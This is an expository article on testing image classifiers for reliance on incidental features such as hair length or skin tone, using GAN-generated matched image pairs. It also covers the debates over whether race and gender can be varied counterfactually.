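# Testing Image Classifiers for Reliance on Incidental Features with GAN-Generated Matched Images

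## What matched images can show that ordinary test sets cannot

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns an answer to a fixed question, such as whether a face is a man's or a woman's or whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. An incidental feature is any property of the picture that should have no bearing on that answer. For example, hair length should not affect a gender classification, and the scanner view should not affect a diagnosis. Classifiers often use such features anyway. One way to test for this is to show the classifier a matched pair, two images that differ in one nameable property (an attribute) and agree in everything else, and see whether its output changes. Matched pairs of photographs hardly exist, so since about 2019 researchers have made them with generative adversarial networks (GANs), neural networks that turn lists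 of numbers into realistic images.

### How a classifier picks up an incidental feature

Engineers train a classifier on a large collection of labelled pictures without telling it which properties to use. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers step by step to reduce the loss, a penalty for wrong or hesitant answers. Any property that correlates with the correct label helps reduce the loss. If most of the women in the training photographs have long hair and most of the men have short hair, hair length predicts the label well and is probably easier to extract from pixels than jaw shape. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe this as simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to settle on the easiest cues to fit when several predict the label.

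*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains why training then does little to correct this reliance. The easy feature lets the network classify the majority, long-haired women and short-haired men, correctly and confidently. The loss on those pictures flattens out, and because training follows the slope of the loss, little pushes the network toward the features that should determine the label. The network can then overfit to the exceptions, short-haired women and long-haired men, by effectively memorizing them individually. It can classify its training pictures very accurately and still have no good way of handling a short-haired woman it has never seen.

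A test score may not reveal any of this. Training and test pictures usually come from a random split of one collection, so both contain the same correlations. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In their training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. All three do well on test pictures from the same source, so the score doesn't show which rule the network learned. The network had learned to use location, and its performance fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved to other corners.

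Real classifiers have done the same with more at stake. Geirhos and colleagues describe one that detected pneumonia successfully in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and then based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate. Delzer and Bender created a case deliberately by stamping a watermark on photographs of celebrities and usually making it bolder on the smiling faces. Heatmaps of the pixels behind each decision showed that a smile classifier relied on the watermark and, in some pictures, ignored the mouth.

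Larger models and better benchmark scores don't reliably reduce reliance on incidental features. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with short text descriptions. One of their benchmarks, UrbanCars, asks whether a car is an urban or a country type. Its makers pasted each type of car onto both urban and country backgrounds, next to objects such as a traffic light or a cow. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the combination of car, background and object it handles worst. Two of the models scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet, the standard test of general recognition, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars were 86.4% and 31.2%. Where only model size varied, larger models gained 2.6 points on ImageNet on average and lost 4.2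 points of worst-group accuracy, though the individual comparisons split almost evenly between gains and losses. Some of the spread in worst-group accuracy may come from difficulty in telling a compact car from a pickup, but no one could have predicted the spread from the ImageNet scores.

UrbanCars can vary car and background independently because a car is easy to cut out and paste onto another background. Hair length, skin tone and age are harder to separate from a face, and most tests of face classifiers have used other methods.

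### Sorting pictures and changing them

The common approach is to gather real pictures, have people annotate them for the attributes of interest, sort them into groups by attribute and compare error rates. Such a collection is called an observational test set because the tester observes the attributes without manipulating them. If error rates differ between groups, the attribute may be correlated with the errors without causing them, and a constructed example shows how misleading this can be.

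A hypothetical gender classifier misclassifies 20% of short-haired women and 5% of long-haired women, whatever their skin tone, and skin tone has no influence on its output. Its test set contains 1,000 dark-skinned women, 80% of whom have short hair, and 1,000 light-skinned women, 10% of whom have short hair.

| | Short hair | Long hair | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women | 160 errors among 800 | 10 errors among 200 | 170 (17%) |
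| Light-skinned women | 20 errors among 100 | 45 errors among 900 | 65 (6.5%) |

The classifier has trouble with short hair, but a tester who sorts only by skin tone will find an error rate of 17% for women with dark skin and 6.5% for women with light skin, and will naturally conclude that the classifier has trouble with dark skin. If half the women in each group had worn their hair short, the error rate would have been 12.5% in both groups.

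The 17% figure is correct, and it matters because dark-skinned women will bear more than twice as many errors if the classifier is used among people like those in the test set. They have every reason to object. But attributing the errors to skin tone gets the cause wrong, which is hair length, and so leads to wrong predictions for other populations and the wrong remedy. Adding pictures of short-haired women of every skin tone to the training data would address the cause directly, whereas adding pictures of dark-skinned women would help mainly because many of them happen to have short hair.

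In this example, the tester could also sort the pictures by hair length and would find that the two skin tones have identical error rates within each length. But somebody must first think of hair length and annotate it, and there must be enough pictures for every combination of skin tone and hair length. With 100 light-skinned women instead of 1,000, only ten would have short hair. The expected number of errors among those ten is two, and about one such sample in nine would contain no errors at all. Every further attribute divides the groups again. This shortage occurs in real test sets. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) found almost no short-haired, light-skinned women in a well-known benchmark of parliamentarians' portraits.

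The alternative is the experimental method used in medicine and the social sciences, which is to change the variable of interest and hold everything else fixed. For the classifier above, the tester would take a face, produce a second version with a different skin tone but the same hair, features, pose and lighting, and compare the classifier's outputs for the two. The outputs would agree across pairs, so the tester would no longer suspect skin tone. In pairs that changed only hair length, the error rate would move between 5% and 20%. The hair-length experiment is useful even when a well-annotated test set already shows the 15-point gap, because in real photographs the gap could come from something that often accompanies short hair, such as age or a lack of makeup.

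A properly matched pair also holds fixed the attributes nobody has annotated, whereas sorting controls only for the annotated ones. Such pairs are hard to get. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention earlier researchers who altered skin color in photographs of real people but thought the same approach too onerous for attributes like hair length. An experiment on faces in general needed a way to manufacture matched pairs.

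### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method that first made this possible. A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator takes a list of random numbers, the latent code, and turns it into an image. The discriminator takes an image, which may be a real one from the training collection or one of the generator's, and returns the probability that it is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police, each forcing the other to improve. In symbols, with $x$ for a real image, $z$ for a latent code, $G$ for the generator and $D$ for the discriminator, the contest is

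$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Training the discriminator increases this quantity by moving $D$ toward 1 on real images and toward 0 on generated ones. Training the generator decreases it by producing images to which the discriminator assigns a high probability of being real. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that with unlimited capacity there is a single solution, in which the generated images follow exactly the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator can do no better than output one half for every image. Actual GANs don't reach this solution, but the theorem explains a problem for bias tests, which is that a generator that succeeds at its task also reproduces the correlations in its training photographs.

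For matched pairs, the useful property is that nearby latent codes give similar images. The generator is a differentiable function, so a small enough change to the numbers going in makes only a small change to the pixels coming out. In principle an image could still stay almost constant over a wide region of codes and then change abruptly. In practice the changes are mostly gradual, and already in 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues could turn one handwritten digit into another by moving in a straight line between two codes. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, ran a simple check on a generator of faces. They took codes whose images a smile classifier had labeled as smiling, picked new codes at random on the lines between them, and found that the classifier labeled 98% of the new images as smiling too. (The judge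 here was the classifier under test, so the figure shows that its answers were steady, and only indirectly that the faces were alike.)

A small step in an arbitrary direction usually changes many features of the image slightly. To change hair length and little else, the tester has to find the right direction, and how easy that is depends on how the generator arranges its codes.

StyleGAN, a generator from the chip company NVIDIA, made it easier to change one attribute of a face without changing others. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) explain why this was difficult with earlier generators, using the example of training photographs that include no long-haired men. Random codes must then never produce a long-haired man, so the space of codes warps to exclude that combination, and moving in a straight line toward longer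 hair may also make a face more feminine. StyleGAN passes the random code through a small network that translates it into an intermediate code. The intermediate codes don't have to follow any fixed distribution, so training can undo much of the warping. On a measure of how cleanly a flat boundary separates codes with an attribute from codes without it, where lower is better, the intermediate codes scored 3.79, against 10.78 for a traditional generator. StyleGAN also produced faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, while the generator that Denton and colleagues trained worked at 128 by 128. A year later, in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) removed some characteristic blemishes that looked like water droplets and added a training penalty that encourages a step of fixed size in the intermediate space to change the image by a fixed amount. NVIDIA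 released the source code and trained networks for both versions, so a group that wanted to test a classifier in 2020 could download a good face generator and concentrate on the test, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did.

Newer image editors can now do much of what GANs do in these tests. Many are diffusion models, which form an image by removing noise in many small steps and can follow written instructions. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) uses one to alter the sex-related features of faces in existing photographs. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) also starts from real pictures, with a written instruction to change the race and gender cues of the face and leave background, pose, clothing and expression alone. A tester with such an editor doesn't need to search a space of codes,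 but the editor may not follow the instruction correctly. The logic of the experiment is the same whichever tool made the images.

### Three conditions

When a classifier's output differs between two matched images, the tester can conclude that the chosen attribute caused the difference only if that attribute changed, nothing else that could affect the output changed, and the images resemble those the classifier will be used on.

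Even the attribute that is supposed to change may not change. Balakrishnan and colleagues intended one of their generated faces to look female, but human observers labeled it male. If the attribute barely changes, a steady output does not show that the classifier ignores it. A generated face has no real person whose hair or age could be checked, so only human observers can judge whether the change took place.

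Keeping everything else that matters fixed is harder. The property the classifier is supposed to detect must not change. In a test of whether makeup affects a smile classifier, for example, the smile must stay the same, or a different answer from the classifier would be correct. Any other feature to which the classifier might respond must also stay the same. An unintended change of either sort can make a classifier seem to rely on a feature it doesn't use, or hide its reliance on one it does. The diffusion editor in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* tends to remove makeup when it alters feminine features, so a classifier that relies on makeup could seem to rely on the shape of the face. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that their method often gave men a beard when it lengthened their hair. They think this is a likely reason why long hair did not raise the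 error rate for men, since the beard would have made the classifier more likely to answer correctly.

Generated images need to resemble those a classifier will encounter in use, because it may behave unusually on unrealistic images, and those results would have little bearing on its use. People now often mistake generated faces for real ones. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports an experiment in which participants had a 20% chance of recognizing a synthetic face made by ChatGPT as synthetic. But a classifier can react to traces that people don't notice, so an image that looks real to people may still differ from a photograph in a way that affects the output. The range of faces also matters. StyleGAN2 was trained on photographs from Flickr, and Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed that its random samples leaned toward Caucasian-looking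 faces. They corrected part of this by choosing latent codes carefully, but they had no tool for working out which combinations of attributes a given generator cannot produce.

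## Choosing the attribute and deciding whether it is incidental

"This smile detector may work badly for men with beards" is too vague to test with matched pairs. The tester first has to specify which classifier output to watch, which attribute to change and by how much, and why the correct answer should stay the same. Denton and colleagues, who tested a smile classifier, ask questions such as "Would the smiling prediction change if this person's hair had been longer?" This specifies the output and the attribute, but not how much longer the hair should be. It also assumes that hair has no bearing on smiling, which is safe, but the same assumption can be hard to defend for other combinations of attribute and output.

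The presence of a beard or moustache is a clear example of an attribute that is incidental to smile detection. A smile is a movement of the mouth and the muscles around it, so a smiling man who grows a beard is still smiling. The classifier gives each image a score from 0 to 1 and labels it "smiling" at 0.5 or above. If adding beards systematically lowers the score, the classifier is probably responding to something it should ignore. The exception is a moustache thick enough to hide the lips, which would leave people unsure whether the man was smiling. Denton and colleagues checked by eye that the smile stayed the same in their edited images.

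The size of the change also limits what the result covers. Denton and colleagues trained their classifier on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that labels each of 40 attributes as present or absent, but hair length, age and skin tone are matters of degree. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested gender classifiers on faces that ranged from pale to dark skin and from short to medium-length hair, with endpoints they had chosen by trial and error. Their hair-length results don't extend to shaved heads or waist-length hair.

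### Reasons for calling an attribute incidental

Machine-learning researchers have no single standard for which features a classifier should ignore. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) reviews how papers justify calling a correlation spurious and finds four reasons: the correlation would not hold on new data (44% of papers), it was irrelevant to the task (36%), using it would do harm (28%), and a human would not use it (18%). Some papers gave more than one reason. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, formally defines a spurious attribute as one that doesn't predict the correct label.

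These grounds can conflict. Hair length predicts gender in many populations, and people use it when they judge a face, so in those populations neither the formal definition nor the comparison with humans makes it incidental. But the correlation is weaker in other populations, and a classifier that depends on hair length will keep misclassifying women with short hair. Someone who calls hair length incidental to gender is relying on these last two points and should state them.

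With matched pairs, the tester can check more directly whether an attribute is incidental by showing both images to people and asking them the question that the classifier has to answer. If people give the same answer for both images and the classifier gives two different ones, the classifier must be wrong about at least one image. If people's answers change with the attribute, they are partly relying on it themselves, and the tester needs a further argument before calling it incidental.

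Earrings may or may not be incidental to perceived gender. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed, after collecting their annotations, that their method tended to add earrings when it made a dark-skinned man's face look female. A gender classifier could use earrings as a cue to do better on dark-skinned women. Whether that is a fault depends on who wears earrings where the classifier is used, so Balakrishnan and colleagues leave the question open. When a face is ambiguous, leaning toward "woman" because of an earring is sensible if almost only women there wear them, but a mistake if men do too.

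A tester can partly settle whether earrings are incidental by adding them to some faces and asking observers from the relevant population to label the faces with and without the earrings. If hardly anyone changes their answer, earrings are incidental for those faces. If many do, the tester can still object to the classifier using earrings, for instance because men who wear them will bear the errors. That objection is a judgment about what the classifier is for, which more annotation won't settle.

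### Attributes as observers perceive them

Balakrishnan and colleagues clarify what observers can judge in a generated face by distinguishing intrinsic attributes, which belong to a person's body or mind, from extrinsic ones, which an onlooker can see and report. Emotion includes an unconscious bodily state and a conscious feeling, which are intrinsic, and an outward display, which is extrinsic and the only part a camera can record. Denton and colleagues likewise stress that their classifier detects smiles, not happiness.

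Gender identity is intrinsic to a person, so a generated face has none. People still see the *Venus de Milo* as a woman and Michelangelo's *David* as a man, though both are marble. Balakrishnan and colleagues use the gender of a generated face to mean the gender a casual observer would report, and they treat the classifier as predicting that report. Their observers rated gender on a five-step scale from male to female, with the middle allowing for doubt, because they couldn't reliably make finer distinctions. The observers agreed closely enough that Balakrishnan and colleagues treated the average ratings as objective quantities.

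This definition makes the experiment possible, but it also hides one kind of error. If observers mistake a woman for a man and the classifier does too, the test counts the classifier as correct. Measuring how often a classifier contradicts the gender people report for themselves requires real people who have reported it.

CelebA's labels include perceived attributes such as "Attractive" and "Chubby". Denton and colleagues point out that the boundaries of such categories depend on the annotators and their instructions. A generator steered by these labels will change whatever visual features the annotators used to assign them.

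### Whether gender and race can be attributes at all

Denton and colleagues chose not to manipulate CelebA's "Male" label, although gender is an obvious attribute to test. The label treats gender as binary and visible, and the celebrities in CelebA show a narrow range of gender expression. An edit based on the label would change a set of features that people conventionally read as masculine or feminine, and publishing the results could suggest that men and women do and should look that way. Denton and colleagues advise researchers to vary observable facial characteristics instead. A year later, Balakrishnan and colleagues did vary gender as observers perceive it.

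Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a more fundamental objection in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* They argue that nobody can change a person's gender or race and keep everything else fixed, even in thought. Causal models of discrimination usually represent sex as a variable with separate effects, such as a person's choice of university department, and assume that one can alter the link between sex and any one effect without disturbing the others. This assumption is called modularity.

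Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. They argue that attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility are part of what Catholicism is, rather than effects that a causal diagram could hold constant to isolate the effect of Catholicism itself. An individual Catholic may skip Mass, but if all Catholics went to temple on Saturdays instead, being Catholic would mean something else. They think sex works the same way, so the association of mathematics with men is part of what being male or female means in our society. They contrast sex with attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejected applicants for their earlobes would be irrational and unkind, but the wrong would differ from sex discrimination because earlobes have no wider social meaning.

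Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise a related problem with statements like "if Nora had not been Latina, she would have received the loan". To assess such a statement, one has to say what being Latina consists of. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social position produced by history and power, they doubt that one can change it for one person in isolation. The change is easy to make sense of only if race is a set of bodily traits, a view they consider scientifically outdated. They add that "the same person, but of another race" is vague, because many imaginary people could count as the closest match to Nora, and the answer may depend on which one the analyst picks.

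### What changing the visible cues can establish

The usual reply is that the test changes visible cues, not anyone's social category. Denton and colleagues say that a beard may correlate strongly with a gender but neither constitutes it nor follows from it. In the social sciences, *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) had already proposed a similar approach, studying the effects of perceived race or sex instead of the actual traits.

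Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, develops the reply using an experiment in which researchers sent employers résumés with typically Black or typically white names. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks. The researchers changed a signal of race rather than any applicant's race, and Weinberger argues that the result is evidence about race only because names reliably indicate race outside the experiment. The researchers had dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African-American but not perceived that way by people in a survey. The same condition applies to faces, so if observers don't read a darker skin tone as a change of race, the pair tests only skin tone.

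Kasirzadeh and Smart reject the appeal to perception because people don't agree on what they perceive when they perceive race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, develop this point with an imaginary society that believes in witches. An anthropologist could study how people there react to warts and a pointy hat, but that would be different from studying how they react to witches. The hat changes how a believer sees the whole scene, so that a woman murmuring and waving a stick appears to be casting a spell.

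This argument has less force against tests of image classifiers than against studies of employers or prosecutors. An experimenter studying employers has to guess which beliefs a name prompts, whereas someone testing a classifier has its complete input and can compare the two images pixel by pixel. If the classifier gives different outputs for the two images, the difference between the images caused this, whatever race is. The tester can stay neutral on whether race causes anything, a position that *Causal Agnosticism About Race* defends.

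But a tester who gives this reply can claim to have measured only the effect of certain cues, over a certain range, as certain observers read them, and not the effect of race or gender as such. The test also misses disadvantages that arise in other ways, for instance because one group tends to have worse photographs. Nor does a changed output amount to discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that calling something discrimination both describes and judges it, which requires an account of what the category means socially and a moral theory of fair treatment. Weinberger, who defends the experiments, agrees that they can't show what makes unequal treatment wrong.

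Even choosing what to hold fixed involves such a judgment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine telling a prosecutor that a Black and a white suspect were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The files now match, but only the white suspect's presence there is unexpected. Similarly, if a tester gives a man and a woman the same short hair, hers is more unusual. The tester could also defend giving each of them a typical hair length as equal treatment, and the two designs will give different results if the classifier relies on hair length.

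### Narrow and bundled changes

Race and gender are each visible through many features, so the tester also has to decide how many features to change. In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) propose treating race as a collection of elements that researchers can study separately. A narrow change alters one element, such as skin tone, while a bundled change alters all the elements that observers use to assign a face to a group, or as many as the tools allow.

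To test programs that score how attractive a picture is, *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) changes only the lightness of the skin, pixel by pixel. This avoids the shifts in pose and composition that come with rewriting an image generator's prompt. However, an earlier study had rejected skin tone as a stand-in for race because it leaves out features such as hair texture and because estimates of it depend heavily on lighting. The 2026 results support the concern about relying on skin tone in generated images. A measure of the scorers' preference between lighter and darker skin was −0.211 on generated faces but +0.032 on real photographs.

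*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* changes several features at once. An image editor adjusts skin tone and subtle facial features until the person looks like a member of one of ten race-gender groups. Only the face is edited, so a face edited to look female may sit on a body that looks male. To check that this mismatch didn't explain the results, the researchers repeated the analysis using only images in which face and body agreed, and the gender effects remained. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) also varies perceived race and gender, but in generated faces. It finds that three systems for deciding whether two pictures show the same person are less accurate for Black and East Asian faces. That is useful to know before deploying such a system, but it doesn't tell an engineer which facial feature causes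 the errors.

A narrow test can identify the feature, but it can also miss an effect that a bundled test would find. Suppose a classifier has these error rates:

| | Straight hair | Tightly curled hair |
|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 5% | 5% |
| Dark skin | 5% | 15% |

Suppose a classifier's error rate is ten points higher on faces with both dark skin and curly hair than on faces with only one of these features or neither. A tester who starts with light-skinned, straight-haired faces will find no effect from darkening the skin alone or curling the hair alone. But lightening the skin alone on dark-skinned, curly-haired faces would lower the error rate by ten points. So a finding that skin tone has no effect doesn't show that race has none, and it may not hold for skin tone on other faces. Testing all four combinations avoids this problem, and Balakrishnan and colleagues build grids of images,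 which they call transects, for this purpose.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to relate the two kinds of change. It treats race as a higher-level description of many lower-level features, much as "red" is a higher-level description of crimson and scarlet. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, we can accurately say that it pecked at an object because the object was red, since any other shade of red would have had the same effect. Similarly, a claim about the effect of race is clear only if different ways of changing the underlying features have roughly the same effect. In the table they don't, so "race raises the error rate by ten points" would be misleading without adding that both features have to change. Mossé and colleagues also require the researcher to state which features count as making up race. They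 accept that people will disagree about the list, and think it is better to disagree openly.

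## Making matched images with a GAN

A latent code often contains 512 numbers, and no single one controls hair length. The tester needs a combination of changes that lengthens the hair and alters little else, and the standard method is to learn it from examples. The tester generates faces from random codes, labels each face for hair length, and fits a simple model that predicts the label from the code. Moving a code in the direction that increases predicted hair length fastest should give the same face with longer hair.

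Two groups published early forms of this method in 2019. Denton and colleagues developed theirs to test a smile classifier. Shen, Gu and colleagues introduced InterFaceGAN in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) to study how generators organize their codes and to edit faces. A year later, Balakrishnan and colleagues extended the idea to grids of images that vary several attributes at once.

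### From labeled faces to a direction

Eyeglasses are a convenient example because a face either has them or doesn't. The method assumes that a flat boundary divides the space of codes, with codes for faces with glasses on one side and codes for bare faces on the other. With two numbers per code the boundary would be a line, and with three it would be a plane. For a code $z$, the model computes a linear score

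$$s(z) = n \cdot z + b$$

where $n$ is a list of numbers as long as the code, $b$ is a single number, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The boundary consists of all codes with a score of zero. The vector $n$, called the normal, is perpendicular to the boundary. If the tester scales $n$ to length 1, the score is the distance from the boundary, positive on the side with glasses and negative on the other.

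This $n$ is the attribute direction. The generator $G$ produces the matched pair $G(z)$ and $G(z + \lambda n)$, and the step from $z$ to $z + \lambda n$ raises the linear score by $\lambda$. A negative $\lambda$ removes the attribute. For an attribute that varies by degree, such as skin tone, the tester can fit a regression to graded labels instead of a boundary between two classes, and use its direction in the same way.

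Shen and colleagues checked how well flat boundaries work on Progressive GAN, a predecessor of StyleGAN. They generated 500,000 faces and had a classifier score each one for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. For each attribute they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces, because the classifier was less reliable on ambiguous ones, such as middle-aged faces for age. They then fitted a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between two groups, to 70% of these faces. On the other 30%, the boundaries agreed with the classifier's labels 95.6% of the time for eyeglasses and 100% for pose. On the remaining 480,000 faces, which were more ambiguous, agreement fell to between 75.3% for age and 90.3% for pose, though some of the disagreement may come from bad labels.

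The step length $\lambda$ must be large enough to make a visible change but small enough that the face still looks like the same person. Random input codes in this generator follow a normal distribution, so fewer than one in a million lies more than 5 units from any given boundary. When Shen and colleagues moved codes beyond that distance along the gender direction, the faces no longer resembled the originals. Denton and colleagues used codes of 128 numbers and kept $\lambda$ between −1 and 1.

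### Who supplies the labels

Labeling 500,000 faces by hand would be very expensive, so Shen and colleagues used a classifier trained on the celebrity photographs of CelebA. This is risky for a bias test. If the labeling classifier relies partly on glasses to judge age, the fitted age direction will point partly toward glasses, and the older face in each pair will tend to wear them. A smile classifier that reacts to glasses but not to age would then seem to react to age. The risk is probably greatest when the labeling classifier and the classifier under test were trained on the same photographs, since they may have picked up the same incidental features.

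Balakrishnan and colleagues generally avoided classifier labels for this reason and paid people to rate the images instead. They generated 5,000 faces from random codes and collected five ratings per face on each of eight scales, seven for attributes and one for how fake the image looked. The 200,000 ratings cost about $2,400, at 1.2 cents each. Shen and colleagues used a hundred times as many faces, but 5,000 were enough to fit usable directions. Labeling generated faces on this scale is now an established practice, and *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* collected 555,000 annotations for its test.

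People's labels can be biased as well. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, examined CelebA's labels, which came from a professional labeling company, and found that the men labeled "Young" looked much older than the women given the same label. Among middle-aged faces, looking male therefore makes the label "Young" more likely, and a model fitted to these labels may give an age direction that also changes gender. Ramaswamy and colleagues judged that five other labels, including "Attractive" and the one for a receding hairline, also depended on perceived gender. They found six more, including those for pale skin and straight hair, to be inconsistent, and often disagreed with how these had been applied. A tester who collects new ratings can at least write clearer instructions, use graded scales and measure how closely the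 raters agree.

Denton and colleagues used CelebA's human labels instead of a labeling classifier. Those labels belong to photographs, but the method needs codes, so they trained an encoder, a network that estimates the code that would produce a given image. They trained it on generated faces, whose codes they knew, and then ran it on the labeled photographs. For each attribute, they fitted a boundary between 800 codes from photographs with the attribute and 800 from photographs without it. The encoder's estimates may have been less accurate for photographs than for generated faces, because it had learned only from generated faces.

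Smiling correlates with several other attributes in CelebA, so a direction for makeup could easily include some smiling, which would invalidate a test of a smile classifier. To prevent this, Denton and colleagues chose their examples so that smiling was equally common among faces with and without makeup, and did the same for the label "Male". This precaution works with any source of labels. In the faces they inspected, expressions stayed constant along the makeup direction, but hairstyle or hair color, which they had not balanced, often changed.

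*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) describes a method that needs no labels for individual attributes. It starts with two collections of medical images, such as scans of patients and of healthy people. The method separates what varies in both collections from what distinguishes one from the other, then makes a counterfactual image by swapping only the distinguishing part. It avoids using a classifier because a classifier's reliance on shortcuts could distort the images. The results still depend on how the collections were assembled. If most of the patients were scanned on a different machine from the healthy people, the swapped part could include the look of that machine's images.

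### Which numbers to change

StyleGAN2 has several sets of numbers that a tester can alter. Both the random input code and the intermediate code have 512 entries. Each layer of the generator then converts the intermediate code into its own style parameters, each of which controls the strength of one channel, a map of some visual feature that the layer computes. A generator of faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 9,088 style parameters in total. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, call the space of these parameters StyleSpace. (Balakrishnan and colleagues worked in the intermediate space, which they confusingly call the "style space".)

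Wu and colleagues measured how well each space separates attributes. They generated 500,000 faces, labeled them with classifiers trained on CelebA, and computed a disentanglement score, which would be 1 if every number in the code affected at most one attribute. The input space scored 0.31, the intermediate space 0.54 and StyleSpace 0.75. The scores depend on how those classifiers recognize attributes, but the differences are large and agree with what other researchers saw in edited faces.

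In *InterFaceGAN*, a longer account of the same method, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared edits in StyleGAN's input and intermediate spaces. Small edits gave similar results in both, but large edits to head pose in the input space also changed the person's skin color, which would confound a test of whether a classifier depends on pose. They also used a face-recognition model to measure how much an edit changed the person's identity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Edits to age scored 0.47 in the input space and 0.28 in the intermediate space.

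An edit can also apply an attribute direction in only some of the generator's layers. StyleGAN has 18 layers, and Shen and colleagues found that changing only the third and fourth raised the gender score by 0.44, compared with 0.45 for all 18. The last ten layers mainly controlled texture, such as skin color and background, and hardly affected any of the five attributes they studied. A gender edit that leaves those ten layers unchanged is therefore almost as strong, and it protects the skin tone.

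Changing one StyleSpace parameter is sometimes enough to change an attribute such as gray hair. To find a parameter that controls gray hair, Wu and colleagues take a few dozen gray-haired faces and look for style parameters whose values are consistently far from the average over all generated faces. Using 1,000 examples per attribute, they found at least one single-parameter control for 16 of the 26 attributes they tried, including gray hair. In trials with gray hair, smiles and sideburns, only 20 examples were needed to put a working control among the top five candidates more than 92% of the time, provided the search covered only parameters that affect the relevant part of the face.

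These controls can be very specific. Wu and colleagues found separate ones for the visibility of an ear, its shape and the presence of an earring. When they made hair gray using a direction from InterFaceGAN, wrinkles also appeared, whereas their own control seemed to change only the hair. StyleSpace is therefore well suited to testing a single visible feature. It was less useful for the ten remaining attributes, including youth and chubbiness, for which no single parameter gave a clean edit. Youth shows in skin, hair and face shape, so a tester who wants to vary apparent age will probably need a direction that combines many parameters.

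### Random faces or real photographs

Denton et al. and Balakrishnan et al. both tested on faces generated from random codes. This is easier because the tester knows every code exactly and can make as many faces as needed, but the faces may not resemble the people the classifier will be used on.

To start from a photograph of a real person, the tester has to find a code that reproduces it, a step called inversion. One method starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts the code to make the generated image more like the photograph. Shen and colleagues report that this took about three minutes per image. An encoder took less than a tenth of a second but preserved identity and facial detail less well.

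Inverting a photograph can change the face before the tester edits anything. When Shen and colleagues inverted photographs with Progressive GAN, the generator tended to produce Western-looking faces even when the person in the photograph was East Asian. StyleGAN did much better. Inversion errors may be larger for groups that were rare in the generator's training data. At a minimum, the tester should compare the edited image with the unedited reconstruction instead of the original photograph, because otherwise a reconstruction error could look like an effect of the attribute.

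A close reconstruction may also be hard to edit. Wu and colleagues inverted photographs into several of StyleGAN2's spaces and found that StyleSpace reproduced them most accurately and the intermediate space least accurately. Edits ranked in the reverse order, looking most natural in the intermediate space. With thousands of numbers to adjust, the search can match a photograph using a combination that the generator would never normally receive, and changing such a code usually produces artifacts. As a compromise, they had an encoder make the first estimate and then adjusted it for only 50 rounds instead of a few thousand.

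### Building a transect

Moving two random faces the same distance along a hair-length direction doesn't give the same result. One may go from long hair to extremely long hair, while the other goes from very short to short. A single direction also doesn't control other attributes, so the tester can't specify a short-haired, dark-skinned woman. Balakrishnan and colleagues' transects solve both problems by moving every face to a common starting point and then stepping to fixed scores on several attributes.

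They used StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ, a collection of portraits from Flickr, and fitted linear models to the 5,000 rated faces. For age, gender, skin color and hair length, they used regression on the graded ratings. For facial hair, makeup and smiling, they found that dividing the ratings into two classes and fitting a boundary between them worked better.

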